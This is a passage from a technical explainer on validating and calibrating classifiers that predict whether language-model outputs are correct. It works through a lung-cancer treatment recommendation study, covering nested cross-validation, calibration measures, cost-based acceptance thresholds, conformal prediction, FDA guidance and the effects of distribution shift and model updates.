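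Run agreement tracked accuracy much more closely at medium effort than at high effort, so the classifier could fail on one setting after training on the others. Even if it succeeded, that would be only weak evidence that it would work on a model from another family.

Xiao and colleagues also tested their classifier on two models left out of its training data, but this test has a similar weakness. One of the two was Qwen3-32B, and the training data included answers from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model in the same family.

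If GPT-5 counts as one family, the lung cancer study has six families to hold out in turn. Holding out all six OpenAI configurations together would be a stricter test, but it would leave only DeepSeek-R1 and Llama for training. Cross-model agreement for each of these would then depend only on the other, and Llama is rarely right.

A held-out model can still affect the training features through cross-model agreement. In the full grid, the agreement score for a GPT-4.1 row depends partly on the answers from the three GPT-5 settings. If GPT-5 is held out to represent a new model, the developer has to recalculate the scores for the training rows without it. The score for a GPT-5 row should count only the five configurations from other families, since a hospital that adds one new model won't have two other versions of it to compare.

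Holding out patients doesn't require any such recalculation, because cross-model agreement compares answers only within a patient.

Six families are too few to establish how well the classifier would do on new models in general. The AUROC varied widely between the models in the study, and one more model like DeepSeek-R1 would noticeably lower the average, so a developer should report the result for each held-out family as well as the average.

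### Choosing features and settings on the training data

Splitting the data by patient is not enough if the developer has already used the test labels to make choices. Datta and Miranda Soberanis showed this with blood samples from 59 people, one sample each, so no person could be on both sides of a split. They ranked 22,277 measurements of gene activity by how strongly they differed between people with and without Parkinson's disease, and kept the highest-ranked ones for the classifier. The AUROC was 0.711 when they ranked the measurements within each training set, and 0.998 when they ranked them once on all 59 people before splitting. With so many measurements, some will match the test labels by chance, and ranking on the full data selects them.

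Selecting measurements by their variance, which uses no labels, caused no such inflation. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (2026) reports a milder case. Selecting features using data from outside the training set raised measured performance by 8.72% on average, even though the researchers tested on one held-out person at a time.

A meta-classifier that uses a few agreement scores involves far fewer choices, but choosing the version with the best test score can still inflate the result when there are few test patients. Suppose a developer compares five feature sets that all have a true AUROC of 0.80, using one model's outputs for 36 test patients. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.085. If the correlation between estimates is 0.8, the best of the five will score about 0.84 on average. The extra 0.04 is due to chance and will disappear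 with new patients.

The same happens if the developer uses the test patients to choose the strength of the penalty or the threshold for accepting an output. Unell and colleagues do not explain how they chose the strength of their penalty. They also compared their five feature sets on the test data, but they report results for all five, and three did about equally well, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of feature set.

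### Nested cross-validation

A developer with plenty of patients can set aside one group for making choices and another for the final test. With 121 patients, both groups would be small. Nested cross-validation instead uses every patient for both purposes, but never for both in the same round:

1. Divide the 121 patients into five groups of about 24, keeping all eight rows of a patient together.
2. Set one group aside as the test group. The other 97 or so patients are the training patients for this round.
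3. Divide the training patients into five smaller groups. For each candidate combination of feature set and penalty, train on four of these groups and score the fifth, until each has been scored once.
4. Choose the combination with the best average result, and fit it to all the training patients. If the classifier needs a threshold, choose it from the scores in step 3.
5. Score the test group, without changing anything afterwards.
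6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other four groups as the test group.

Baygin and colleagues give the number of times the developer has to fit the classifier. With K_o outer groups, K_i inner groups and L candidate combinations, it is

$$K_o\,(K_i L + 1)$$

Five feature sets and four penalty values make 20 combinations, so the procedure requires 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 fits. Fitting that many logistic regressions takes minutes, and the developer doesn't have to run the language models again.

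The chosen settings may differ across the five rounds, so the result describes the whole procedure rather than one particular classifier. To produce a classifier for actual use, the developer applies steps 3 and 4 to all 121 patients.

To test on new models as well, the developer pairs each of the five patient groups with each of the six model families, for 30 rounds. In each round, the training data exclude both the patients and the model family used in the test. If the settings should work on new models, step 3 should hold out families too.

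The main gain is precision. A typical model would have about 40 correct and 81 wrong outputs in the tests instead of 12 and 24. At an AUROC of 0.80, Hanley and McNeil's formula then gives a standard error of 0.046 instead of 0.085. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the five classifiers share much of their training data, so their results are not independent.

Researchers disagree about how to combine the five test groups. Datta and Miranda Soberanis pool the predictions and calculate one AUROC, because a small group may contain too few cases of one class. Varoquaux objects to pooling because each patient in the pool also helped to train the classifiers that scored patients in the other groups. Scores from different rounds may also be on slightly different scales. Calculating an AUROC within each group and averaging the results avoids comparing scores across rounds, but Llama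 has only about 14 correct outputs, an average of fewer than three per group. If a group contains none, Llama's AUROC can't be calculated for that group. A developer can reduce this risk by balancing the labels across groups while keeping each patient's rows together.

Varoquaux also advises against leaving out one patient at a time, and recommends test groups of 10% to 20% of the data with several repetitions. Each repetition needs a new division of the patients. Datta and Miranda Soberanis warn that shuffling the rows does not produce a new division with GroupKFold, a common tool for grouped splits in the software library scikit-learn.

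Nested cross-validation is unnecessary if the developer fixes the features, the penalty and the threshold before looking at any labels. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with all of a patient's data in the same fold, is then enough and needs only five fits.

Neither method protects against choices the developer makes after seeing earlier results on the same patients. Saeb and colleagues consider this hidden reuse of test data the most important remaining problem with subject-wise testing. They recommend keeping the test data separate from the start or running a preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting new data.

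## From scores to probabilities and decisions to accept

A hospital that wants to follow some of a model's recommendations without a physician's check needs to know how likely each one is to be right. A high AUROC does not tell it this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A score s is a probability only if the classifier is calibrated:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

Calibration isn't enough by itself either. Mbacke and colleagues point out that a classifier that always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated. Giving every lung cancer recommendation a probability of 0.31 would meet the definition of calibration, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which recommendations to trust.

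### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares scores with results in groups. A researcher divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, usually of equal width, and puts each output into the bin that contains its score. With n_b for the number of outputs in bin b, ȳ_b for the share of them that are correct and s̄_b for their average score,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b \rvert$$

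The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between score and label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Take ten outputs. Five score 0.9, and three of these are correct. The other five score 0.3, and one of these is correct. The ECE is ½ × |0.6 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.2 − 0.3|, or 0.20. For the Brier score, a correct output with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, while at 0.3 the figures are 0.49 and 0.09. The sum is 2.5, so the Brier score is 0.25. Two other sets of scores for the same outputs give:

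| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Lower is better for both calibration measures. The ECE cannot distinguish the useful classifier in the second row from the useless one in the third, but the Brier score can, because it also improves when a classifier separates correct outputs from wrong ones. The original classifier has a slightly worse Brier score than one that gives every output the same number, even though it ranks the outputs fairly well.

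The ECE is also unreliable in small samples. With 36 test outputs in ten bins, each bin holds three or four, so the share of correct outputs in a bin can easily be far from its true value. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would then typically have an ECE between 0.1 and 0.2.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest common repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number τ. With z for the logit of the original score,

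$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/\tau}}$$

A τ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a τ below 1 pushes them away from it. With τ = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. The temperature τ is unrelated to the language model's sampling temperature.

The developer chooses τ on labelled cases that the classifier was not trained on, usually by minimising the cross-entropy. Mbacke and colleagues minimise the ECE instead, which cut it from 0.322 to 0.016 for GPT-4.1's stated confidence on Natural Questions.

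A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and dividing 0 by τ leaves it at 0. Temperature scaling therefore can't help when all the scores are too high. In the ten-output example, turning 0.9 into 0.6 takes a τ of 5.4, but turning 0.3 into 0.2 takes a τ of 0.6. A developer would need to fit an intercept as well as a slope:

$$\text{logit}(p) = a + bz$$

Here a = −0.89 and b = 0.59 give the right values for both groups. The developer needs more labelled cases to fit two numbers than to fit one.

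### Equal class weights in the lung cancer classifier

The lung cancer classifier's scores are probably too high in just this way. In training, Unell and colleagues gave each correct output 0.69/0.31, or 2.2, times the weight of a wrong one, which multiplies the predicted odds of being correct by the same factor. On the logit scale this adds log 2.2, or about 0.8. Subtracting it again gives the probability:

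$$\text{logit}(p) = \text{logit}(s) - \log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With a base rate π of 0.31, the correction is large:

| Classifier's score | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 |

A recommendation is more likely right than wrong only if its score is above 0.69. Unell and colleagues call the scores calibrated, but they appear to report no ECE, Brier score or calibration plot. In their example, an oncologist uses the score to decide whether to follow the guideline recommendation for a second-line therapy. An oncologist who saw a score of 0.6 would think the recommendation was probably right, when its chance of being right was about 40%.

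The weighting did not harm the reported AUROC or F1 score. The F1 score uses a score cut-off of 0.5, which corresponds to a true probability of about 0.31, and F1 for correct outputs is generally highest at a probability cut-off below 0.5.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (*Tipping the Balance*, 2026) measured the effect of balancing on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They made the two classes equally common by deleting common cases, duplicating rare ones, or creating rare ones by interpolation. The AUROC changed by 0.01 or less on average and never improved. The Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. They did not test class weights, but duplicating rare cases has nearly the same effect on a regression as giving them more weight.

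Andersen and colleagues summarise earlier simulations in which recalibration could not always fully correct the miscalibration. For a logistic regression, subtracting the shift should remove most of it. However, the strong penalty in the lung cancer classifier shrinks its weights, which tends to leave the scores too close together, and spreading them out would require a slope b above 1. The correction also uses the average base rate of the eight model configurations, so it could still leave Llama's probabilities too high, since Llama was right for only 11% of patients. It is cleaner to train without class weights and check the calibration for each model.

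### An acceptance threshold from costs

Once the scores are probabilities, a hospital can derive its threshold from what mistakes cost. Let C_wrong be the cost of accepting a wrong output and C_review the cost of needlessly reviewing a correct one. Accepting an output with probability p has an expected cost of (1 − p) C_wrong, and sending it to review has an expected cost of p C_review. Accepting is cheaper when

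$$p > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{wrong}} + C_{\text{review}}}$$

In the lung cancer study, a physician took 46.5 minutes per patient at $500 an hour, so a review costs about $388. Suppose acting on a wrong recommendation costs ten times as much, or $3,875. Accepting a wrong recommendation then costs about $3,488 more than reviewing it, so the probability of being correct above which to accept a recommendation is 3,488/(3,488 + 388), or 0.90.

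The threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a score of 0.95 on the classifier's uncorrected scale. A hospital that applied 0.90 to the uncorrected scores would accept recommendations with a true probability of being correct as low as 0.80. At that probability, accepting a recommendation has an expected cost of 0.2 × $3,875, or $775, which is twice the price of a review.

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. The double annotations suggest that physicians are wrong roughly 18% of the time. At that rate, if their mistakes do as much harm as the model's, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.72. It is hard to decide how much harm to assign to a wrong cancer treatment, but any fixed threshold implies a value. For example, a hospital that accepts everything above 0.5 is treating C_wrong and C_review as equal.

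### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows what each threshold would mean for the workload and the error rate. To draw it, a researcher lowers the threshold step by step and plots the error rate among accepted outputs (the risk) against the share of outputs accepted (the coverage). The six outputs from the AUROC example give these points:

| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted |
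|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 6 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 3 of 6 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4 of 6 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 5 of 6 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 6 of 6 | 50% |

At full coverage, the risk is the model's overall error rate. A hospital that tolerates a 40% error rate would look for the largest coverage at which the risk is at most 40%, which here is five outputs in six. The curve can fall as well as rise as coverage increases, and its left end is always the noisiest part because it is computed from the fewest outputs.

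The error rate among accepted outputs is usually lower than 1 minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, an output that just passes has a 10% chance of being wrong, but most accepted outputs score higher. If the classifier is calibrated, the expected error rate is 1 minus the accepted outputs' average predicted probability of being correct, which a hospital can calculate without new labels.

Unlike the ROC curve, the risk-coverage curve depends on the base rate. This matters a great deal for the lung cancer task. If the scores of correct and wrong outputs followed two normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 and a base rate of 0.31 would give:

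| Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 5% | 15% |
| 5% | 32% | 14% | 26% |
| 20% | 64% | 34% | 41% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% |

At the 0.90 threshold from the cost example, the hospital would accept only about 1% of the recommendations. The real curve may differ, especially at the top of the ranking, but an AUROC of 0.80 is not enough to automate much of a task that the models usually get wrong.

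### Abstention on an Apple device

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the simplest acceptance rule, which uses only agreement between runs. They used the version of Apple's on-device language model, with about 3 billion parameters, that outside developers can build into their apps. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, with an AUROC of 0.47 and an ECE of 0.70. A classifier using 15 visible features of the text, such as length and hedging, reached an AUROC of only 0.55 on the model's confident answers.

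The rule samples five answers to each question and abstains if they disagree too much, with the cut-off tuned on separate questions. The agreement score had an AUROC of 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Those figures seem to base the correctness label on the most common sampled answer. With the label Pandey and colleagues used to compare agreement with other signals, the AUROCs were 0.749 and 0.789.

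On 103 factual questions, the rule raised accuracy from 42.7% to 82.8%, at a coverage of 28.2%. The model abstained on 74 questions under the rule, which reduced its wrong answers from 59 to 5 but also its right answers from 44 to 24. The 82.8% is based on only 29 answers, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 65% to 92%.

The accepted answers still had an ECE of 0.172. This equals the gap between their 82.8% accuracy and 100%, as if the system treated every accepted answer as certain. Agreement had identified the better answers, but measuring their accuracy required labelled cases.

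Pandey and colleagues also used 76 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that does not exist. Confident made-up answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. This result is hard to interpret without the coverage on ordinary questions, because a system that never answered anything would get 0%.

### Errors caught and correct answers withheld

Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, report the two sides of this trade-off separately, as the share of wrong answers that a classifier catches and the share of correct answers that it withholds. Subtracting each share from one gives the coordinates of a point on the ROC curve. Their classifier is a small neural network that uses the language model's activations rather than agreement between runs.

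One task was to predict whether India's Supreme Court accepted or rejected an appeal, for 1,517 test cases. With activations from each model's last three layers, the results were:

| Model | Errors caught | Correct answers withheld | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 34% | 55% | 85% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 30% | 59% | 77% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 10% | 59% | 74% | 72% |

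Which system is best depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to withhold a correct one for review. Santra and colleagues calculate a net gain by subtracting the number of correct answers withheld from the number of errors caught, which treats the two as equally important. With equal weights, the Llama and Qwen systems are about even, with roughly 25 mistakes of either kind per 100 cases. If an accepted error is nine times as bad as a needless review, as in the lung cancer example, the Llama system's weighted total of mistakes is less than half the Qwen system's.

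The classifier for Llama had an AUROC of 0.951 on cases held back from the training file. On the test file, it caught 85% of errors but also withheld 34% of correct answers, which would fit an AUROC of only about 0.85. The different mix of verdicts in the test file may explain part of the drop.

Santra and colleagues also tried reversing the flagged answers instead of withholding them, which gave Llama an accuracy of 75% at full coverage. This works only with two possible answers, because with 48 possible treatments, for example, knowing that one is wrong doesn't identify the right one. The result also suggests that the classifier may have learned to predict the verdict rather than to recognise errors, since the model's answer and whether it is correct together determine the verdict.

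### The cost of repeated runs

Sampling k answers takes about k times as much computation as sampling one. On a phone, this drains the battery faster and takes longer. Pandey and colleagues found that five samples gave most of the benefit, and suggest sampling repeatedly only for high-stakes questions. The samples are independent, so a device can generate them in parallel, which saves time but not energy.

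The lung cancer classifier requires ten runs of each of eight configurations, or 80 runs per patient. A patient's notes average about 55,000 characters, so the models process about 4.4 million characters of notes, or roughly 1.1 million tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, this costs about $2 per patient, excluding the guideline text and the models' reasoning.

The computation costs little next to a $388 review, but the hospital pays for it for every patient and saves a review only when it accepts the recommendation. In the example with a threshold of 0.90 and a coverage of 1%, the hospital saves about $1 per patient after subtracting the damage from accepted errors, which is less than the computation costs. On a task with a higher base rate or a lower cost of errors, the savings could easily exceed the cost of computation.

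### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability for one answer. The user picks an error rate α, and the method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Mbacke and colleagues note that conformal prediction still needs an uncertainty score to build the sets, so it complements a meta-classifier rather than replacing it.

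For treatment recommendations, a simple version would work like this:

1. For each of n labelled patients, find the share of runs that gave the correct treatment.
2. Sort these shares from highest to lowest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 36 patients and α = 0.1, this is the 34th.
3. For a new patient, include every treatment whose share of runs is at least that high.

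The guarantee holds for any language model and any score, however bad, but a bad score produces large sets. If the correct treatment appeared in none of the runs for three or more of the 36 patients, the 34th share would be 0, and every set would contain all 48 treatments.

The method assumes that the labelled patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Patients drawn at random from the same population satisfy this assumption. Here too, a developer should count patients rather than rows. The guarantee can fail if the language model or the hospital's patients change after the labelled cases are collected.

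Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients get large sets that always contain the right treatment, and 20 get a single treatment that is right half the time. The sets contain the right treatment for 90% of patients, which meets a 90% guarantee, but a hospital that accepted only the single-treatment sets would be wrong half the time.

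### What the FDA guidance covers

Unell and colleagues cite the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) for their ROC curves. This guidance covers only software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images, such as polyps on a CT scan. It excludes even software that diagnoses disease from such images, and its recommendations are not binding. In July 2026, the FDA still listed this version as final.

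The ROC curves in the guidance also differ in that they measure how well clinicians read images with the software's help, typically compared with how well they read the same images without it. The FDA recommends including a summary of the ROC curve in the main analysis and reporting sensitivity and specificity as a secondary result. It wants sensitivity and specificity to come from clinicians' explicit decisions, such as whether to recall a patient. Nobody seems to have done an equivalent lung cancer study, which would compare oncologists' treatment decisions with and without the classifier's scores.

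The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general is more relevant here. In it, the FDA lists AUROC among its example performance measures, with sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive results that are correct, and asks for confidence intervals on all of them. The FDA also asks for performance at each operating point, which for a meta-classifier would mean each acceptance threshold.

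Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that advises clinicians must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition of a medical device: it does not analyse medical images or signals, it works with medical information, it supports a professional's decisions, and it lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. A system that shows an oncologist the path through the guideline might meet all four. One that accepts high-scoring recommendations without review probably would not, because the hospital would be relying on the software for the decision.

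## What happens when patients, tasks or models change

A developer fits a meta-classifier and chooses its threshold on past cases, but the hospital that uses it may see different cases. The effect of such a distribution shift depends on whether the mix of cases, the base rate, or the link between agreement and correctness has changed.

### Case mix, base rate and the meaning of agreement

Suppose a hospital starts a screening programme and sees many more patients with early-stage tumours, on which a model's runs usually agree. If outputs with a given level of agreement are still as likely to be correct as before, a calibrated classifier stays calibrated, but its AUROC can change. For example, suppose the model is right for 80% of patients when agreement is high and for 20% when it is low. The AUROC is 0.80 if agreement is high for half the patients, but 0.64 if it is high for 90% of them,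 because most wrong outputs then also have high agreement and the classifier gives them the same score as most correct ones.

If the hospital extends the system to a cancer with a simpler guideline, the model is right more often, so the base rate (the share of outputs that are correct) rises. If correct and wrong outputs still get the same distributions of scores as before, the AUROC stays the same because it does not depend on the base rate, but the predicted probabilities of correctness are now too low.

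A revised guideline can change the link between agreement and correctness. Suppose the revision replaces the recommended treatment for 20 patients whom the model used to get right with high agreement. If the model still relies on the old guideline, every run continues to recommend the old treatment:

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement (40 patients) | 32 right, 8 wrong | 12 right, 28 wrong |
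| Low agreement (60 patients) | 12 right, 48 wrong | 12 right, 48 wrong |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Recommendations with high agreement used to have an 80% chance of being correct and now have a 30% chance. If the guideline revision had affected all 32 patients, the AUROC would be 0.27, and the classifier would usually rank wrong recommendations above correct ones. Measuring agreement across models would not help if the other models also relied on the old guideline.

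| Change | AUROC | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Can rise or fall | Still right |
| Base rate | Unchanged | All too high or all too low |
| Link between agreement and correctness | Usually changes, and can fall below 0.5 | Wrong, in a pattern that only labels can reveal |

Real changes often combine these types. For example, new patients' notes may leave out a test result that the model then treats as normal in every run, which lowers its accuracy without lowering its agreement. This looks like a change in case mix, but it also makes answers with the same level of agreement less likely to be correct.

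### One threshold at three base rates

Suppose a threshold accepts a share t of the correct outputs and a share f of the wrong ones. With a base rate of π, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Take a threshold that accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. The table applies it at the lung cancer study's base rates, 34% for the seven stronger configurations and 11% for Llama, and at 80%, which would represent a much easier task. For 100 outputs, the results would be:

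| Base rate | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Coverage | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 27.2 | 19.8 | 47% | 58% |
| 11% | 8.8 | 26.7 | 36% | 25% |
| 80% | 64.0 | 6.0 | 70% | 91% |

The threshold and the ROC curve are the same in all three rows. A hospital that tested the system at a base rate of 80% would find that nine in ten accepted recommendations were right. If it then used the same threshold at a base rate of 11%, only one in four would be right. Coverage would fall by only half, so the system would still appear to work.

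If only the base rate has changed, a hospital can correct the probabilities by adding a constant to every logit:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \text{logit}(p_{\text{old}}) + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

If a classifier calibrated at a base rate of 34% gives a probability of 0.60, the corrected probability is 0.26 at a base rate of 11% and 0.92 at a base rate of 80%. The earlier correction for equal class weights is this formula with an old base rate of one half.

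### Early tests on unfamiliar questions

Research on this problem for question answering starts with *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020). They trained BERT, a small language model from before the chatbot era, on questions about Wikipedia articles. It answered each question by selecting a phrase from a passage. Half the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, and the other half came from a different dataset, such as one with questions about news stories.

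The model's own probabilities were a poor guide on this mixture, because it was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to predict whether each answer was correct. Its seven features were the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the model's five highest answer probabilities. One version learned from 3,200 familiar questions. Another learned from 1,600 familiar questions and 1,600 from a second dataset, which was never the one used in the test. Averaged over 20 pairings of datasets, the share of questions each method could answer at a given accuracy was:

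| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Classifier, familiar questions only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier, familiar questions and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

So labelled examples from a second dataset helped even though the test questions came from a third. They helped more when they were used to train the classifier than when they were used to train the language model. When Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on them and ranked its answers by its highest probability, coverage at 80% accuracy was 51.8%. But coverage with all these methods was far below what a perfect ranking would give, especially at 90% accuracy.

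The researchers also tried something close to repeated runs. They processed each question 30 times with different random parts of the network switched off, and averaged the probability of the chosen answer. This average needed no correctness labels and reached 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly better than the trained classifier. The variance of the same 30 probabilities reached only 24.5%, so the benefit of repeated runs depended heavily on how the researchers summarised them.

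### Moving a classifier from one model to another

Pedapati and colleagues tested in 2024 whether a classifier trained on one model's answers works for another model on the same dataset. Their logistic regression used agreement between answers to original and altered prompts. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the AUROCs were:

| Classifier trained on | Llama-2-13B's answers | Flan-UL2's answers | Mistral-7B's answers | GPT-4's answers |
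|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

These were the largest losses on any of the four question-answering sets. Across all 48 transfers, the AUROC of a classifier trained on a different model was on average only 0.02 lower than that of the classifier trained on the model being scored. The largest drop was 0.08, when the Llama classifier scored Flan-UL2's answers to CoQA.

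These results measure only how well the classifiers ranked answers. When a classifier trained on one model was applied to another, its probabilities may still have been wrong, especially if the two models differed in accuracy. The models are also old, and none of them is a reasoning model.

The weights seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the model. For all four models, the most important feature on SQuAD, another set of questions about passages, was the overlap between answers after the researchers reordered the passage's sentences. On TriviaQA, which has no passages, it was the overlap between answers to an unchanged prompt. This suggests that moving a classifier to a new dataset would hurt its performance more than moving it to a new model. Pedapati and colleagues expected this too but did not test it.

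### Moving to another dataset

Xiao and colleagues' text-reading classifier kept its AUROC when the task changed from exam questions to trivia, but its probabilities became much less accurate. Results for probes on activations vary more.

Tan and colleagues trained probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, and the other way round. They did this separately for errors that varied between runs and for errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Averaged over four models and both datasets, the AUROCs work out at:

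| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (no training) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a second model's activations added | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The probe's score fell by 0.02 on errors that varied and by 0.06 on repeated errors when the dataset changed. On the new dataset, it still did about as well as semantic entropy on varied errors and far better on repeated ones. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of error. The two datasets are also similar, since both consist of questions with short factual answers.

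A probe can do much worse on less similar data. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had AUROCs from 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a benchmark of made-up answers, so they tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the relevant information, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one learned from TruthfulQA. Training on three datasets together raised the AUROC on a fourth by 0.23 to 0.42 in the three models with reported gains. This agrees with the BERT result that a classifier does better on new data if its training data come from more than one source.

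Features that work best on familiar data may not work best on new data. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of internal features on seven datasets. Raw activations and attention patterns did best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but they lost much of their lead on other datasets. Compressed features, such as the highest word probabilities or the spread of activations across layers, kept more of their performance. More complex classifiers generally transferred worse than linear ones.

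Srey and colleagues then tried a harder test, applying probes trained on about 7,000 short benchmark answers to single claims from longer texts about people, cities, films and similar subjects. The probes had no labels from the new texts. They were not consistently better or worse than scores that need no training, including semantic entropy over five samples. The probes were among the best methods for one Qwen model, while the untrained scores were often as good or better for a Gemma and a Llama model. Some features that worked in one subject area performed close to chance in another.

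*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 error detectors on 17 datasets, ranging from trivia to code and tool use, and reached a similar conclusion. The best detector depended on both the task and the model. Access to a model's internals raised the best performance a detector could reach, but did not reliably make detectors better.

These studies do not show that agreement generally transfers better than text or internal features, because none of them trained an agreement-based classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. Agreement does have the practical advantage that a developer can compute it the same way for any model, while a probe works only for the model it was trained on. Higher agreement is also rarely evidence against an answer, so its weight is unlikely to have the wrong sign on a new task, as the weights of the TruthfulQA probes in effect did. But the right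 weight can vary widely in size between tasks, and a classifier that ranks answers well may still give the wrong probabilities.

### Why a model update is a hard case

A classifier may become less reliable when a provider replaces the model, even if the patients and the guideline stay the same, because the new model may repeat itself more without being right more often. In Ding's audit, 36% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers with an agreement of at least 0.8 were wrong, compared with 48% of GPT-4.1's. If a user accepted all answers at or above that threshold, switching from mini to GPT-4.1 would raise the number accepted from 62 to 77 of every 100, and the number of errors among them from 22 to 37.

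The higher coverage would look like an improvement. A classifier trained on mini would also give higher average confidence after the switch, because it would treat the extra agreement as extra accuracy. The two models are different sizes from the same family, not successive versions, but an update that changed agreement in this way would cause the same error.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among models with similar benchmark accuracy, the more consistent ones tended to be more vulnerable to mistakes in deployment. This relationship disappeared in comparisons within a single model. When an update replaces a model with a more consistent one, a classifier may therefore overestimate how likely the new model's answers are to be correct, even if it was right to rate the old model's consistent answers above its inconsistent ones.

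*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports more encouraging results from tests of six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four datasets. Larger versions were more accurate and answered more consistently across paraphrased questions, and turning on long reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency. So greater consistency often comes with greater accuracy, but the size of that gain can differ from one update to the next, and a classifier has to account for it.

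If a classifier uses cross-model agreement, replacing one model also affects the scores of all the others. With eight models, a changed answer from one can move the cross-model agreement of each of the other seven by 1/7. A hospital may therefore need to refit the classifier even if the model whose recommendations its doctors see has not changed.

A model update takes less work to handle than a guideline revision, which makes some of the oncologists' answers out of date. Those answers are about the patients, so they remain valid when only the model changes. A developer can run the new model on the old cases, compute new features and correctness labels, and refit the classifier without further help from an oncologist. With ten runs for each of 121 patients, this takes 1,210 runs.

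### Temperature, number of runs and prompt

A hospital can also cause a shift by changing the model's settings. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, giving 0.84 and 0.16. The expected agreement rises from about 0.7 to 0.84, although the model itself hasn't changed. A classifier trained at the higher temperature would therefore overestimate the probability that these answers are correct.

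When there are only two possible answers, changing the temperature does not change how cases rank by expected agreement, so the AUROC may fall only slightly unless the temperature is so low that nearly all scores are close to 1. The effect on longer answers is harder to predict, because the temperature affects every word and an early word can change the rest of the answer. Some providers do not let users set the temperature, so an update can change it.

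Using fewer runs also raises the scores. Take a patient for whom the model is equally likely to recommend either of two treatments:

| Number of runs | Average run agreement | Chance that all runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.56 | Practically zero |

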